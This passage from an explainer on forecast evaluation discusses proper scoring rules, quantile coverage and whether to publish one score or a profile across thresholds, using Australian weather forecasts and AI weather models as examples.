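System A is better for someone who wants a typical waiting time, but a traveller who books her flight for the day A gives as its 0.9-quantile will miss it about one time in four.

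The developer should therefore ask the model for a full distribution, or at least a set of quantiles, and report several scores together. A sensible set is the CRPS, computed on logarithms when sizes vary greatly, and the quantile scores at a low, a middle and a high level. The CRPS penalises A's narrow spread too lightly for this audience, and the quantile score at the high level makes up for that. The developer should also check coverage, since even the best language model in the test described earlier captured only 79% of outcomes in its 90% intervals. Coverage should be checked separately for each subject, because a model can be vague about sport and overconfident about medicine.

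If a model has a good distribution but answers "about a month", these scores don't measure what the user reads. The developer should also sample the actual answers and score the numbers in them. A traveller who plans around a reply that gives only the median has a 50% chance of missing her flight, however good the model's distribution is.

### One announced score or a profile

People who evaluate forecasts disagree about whether to settle on one score in advance or to publish a profile of results over many decisions.

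The best argument for one score is that forecasters need a clear target. Australia's wind forecasts were ill-defined for years, according to Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*. The automated system forecast the median wind at each full hour, while meteorologists forecast something closer to the strongest sustained wind within the hour, which suited warnings better. Neither approach was wrong, but comparing them made little sense. The Bureau of Meteorology then defined the two forecasts separately, and a simple formula for the hourly maximum beat both older versions at every lead time.

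Publishing a single score also prevents developers from advertising only the measure on which their model came first. Shahroudi and colleagues add that a large set of measures is hard to analyse systematically.

The best argument for a profile of scores across thresholds is that a single score can hide which users a forecast serves badly. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, compared forecasts of the daily chance of thunderstorms over the seas north of Australia. Whether the meteorologists or the automated system did better depended on the probability at which a user acts. One of the meteorologists' routine edits raised the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30% wherever the chance of rain was above 34%, so that the public forecast would show a thunderstorm symbol. This edit can suit people who look at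 the symbol but mislead someone who acts at a 25% chance. An average over all thresholds combines the results for both groups.

Some papers on AI weather models already publish a profile of this kind, called relative economic value. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always acting or never acting, whichever is cheaper. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that one day ahead, a single forecast had value only for users with cost ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.89. A user protecting against disasters at a cost ratio of 0.03 would therefore gain nothing from the single forecast.

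But profiles can be lenient too. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on an AI system for extreme rain, reports the value for each cost ratio at whichever probability threshold worked best on the test data. If the system forecasts 50% when the true chance is 10%, this method scores the forecast as if users had already learned to discount it. A Murphy diagram takes the forecast at face value, so it would penalise the error, but it wouldn't show what kind of error it was. For that, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends adding a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequencies against forecast probabilities.

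The disagreement matters much more when the forecaster must issue one number or one warning than when she issues a full distribution. Her honest distribution has the best expected result under every proper score, so publishing ten such scores gives her no reason to distort it. But a ship's captain who should act on a 5% chance of a storm needs a different warning from one who should wait for 30%, and a service that issues only one warning has to choose between them and say which it chose.

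An evaluator who needs a single winner can publish the whole profile and choose the winner by a weighted sum of the scores, because a weighted sum of proper scores is itself proper. As with crossing Murphy curves, she should fix the weights beforehand. Developers will still put most of their effort into whatever carries the most weight.
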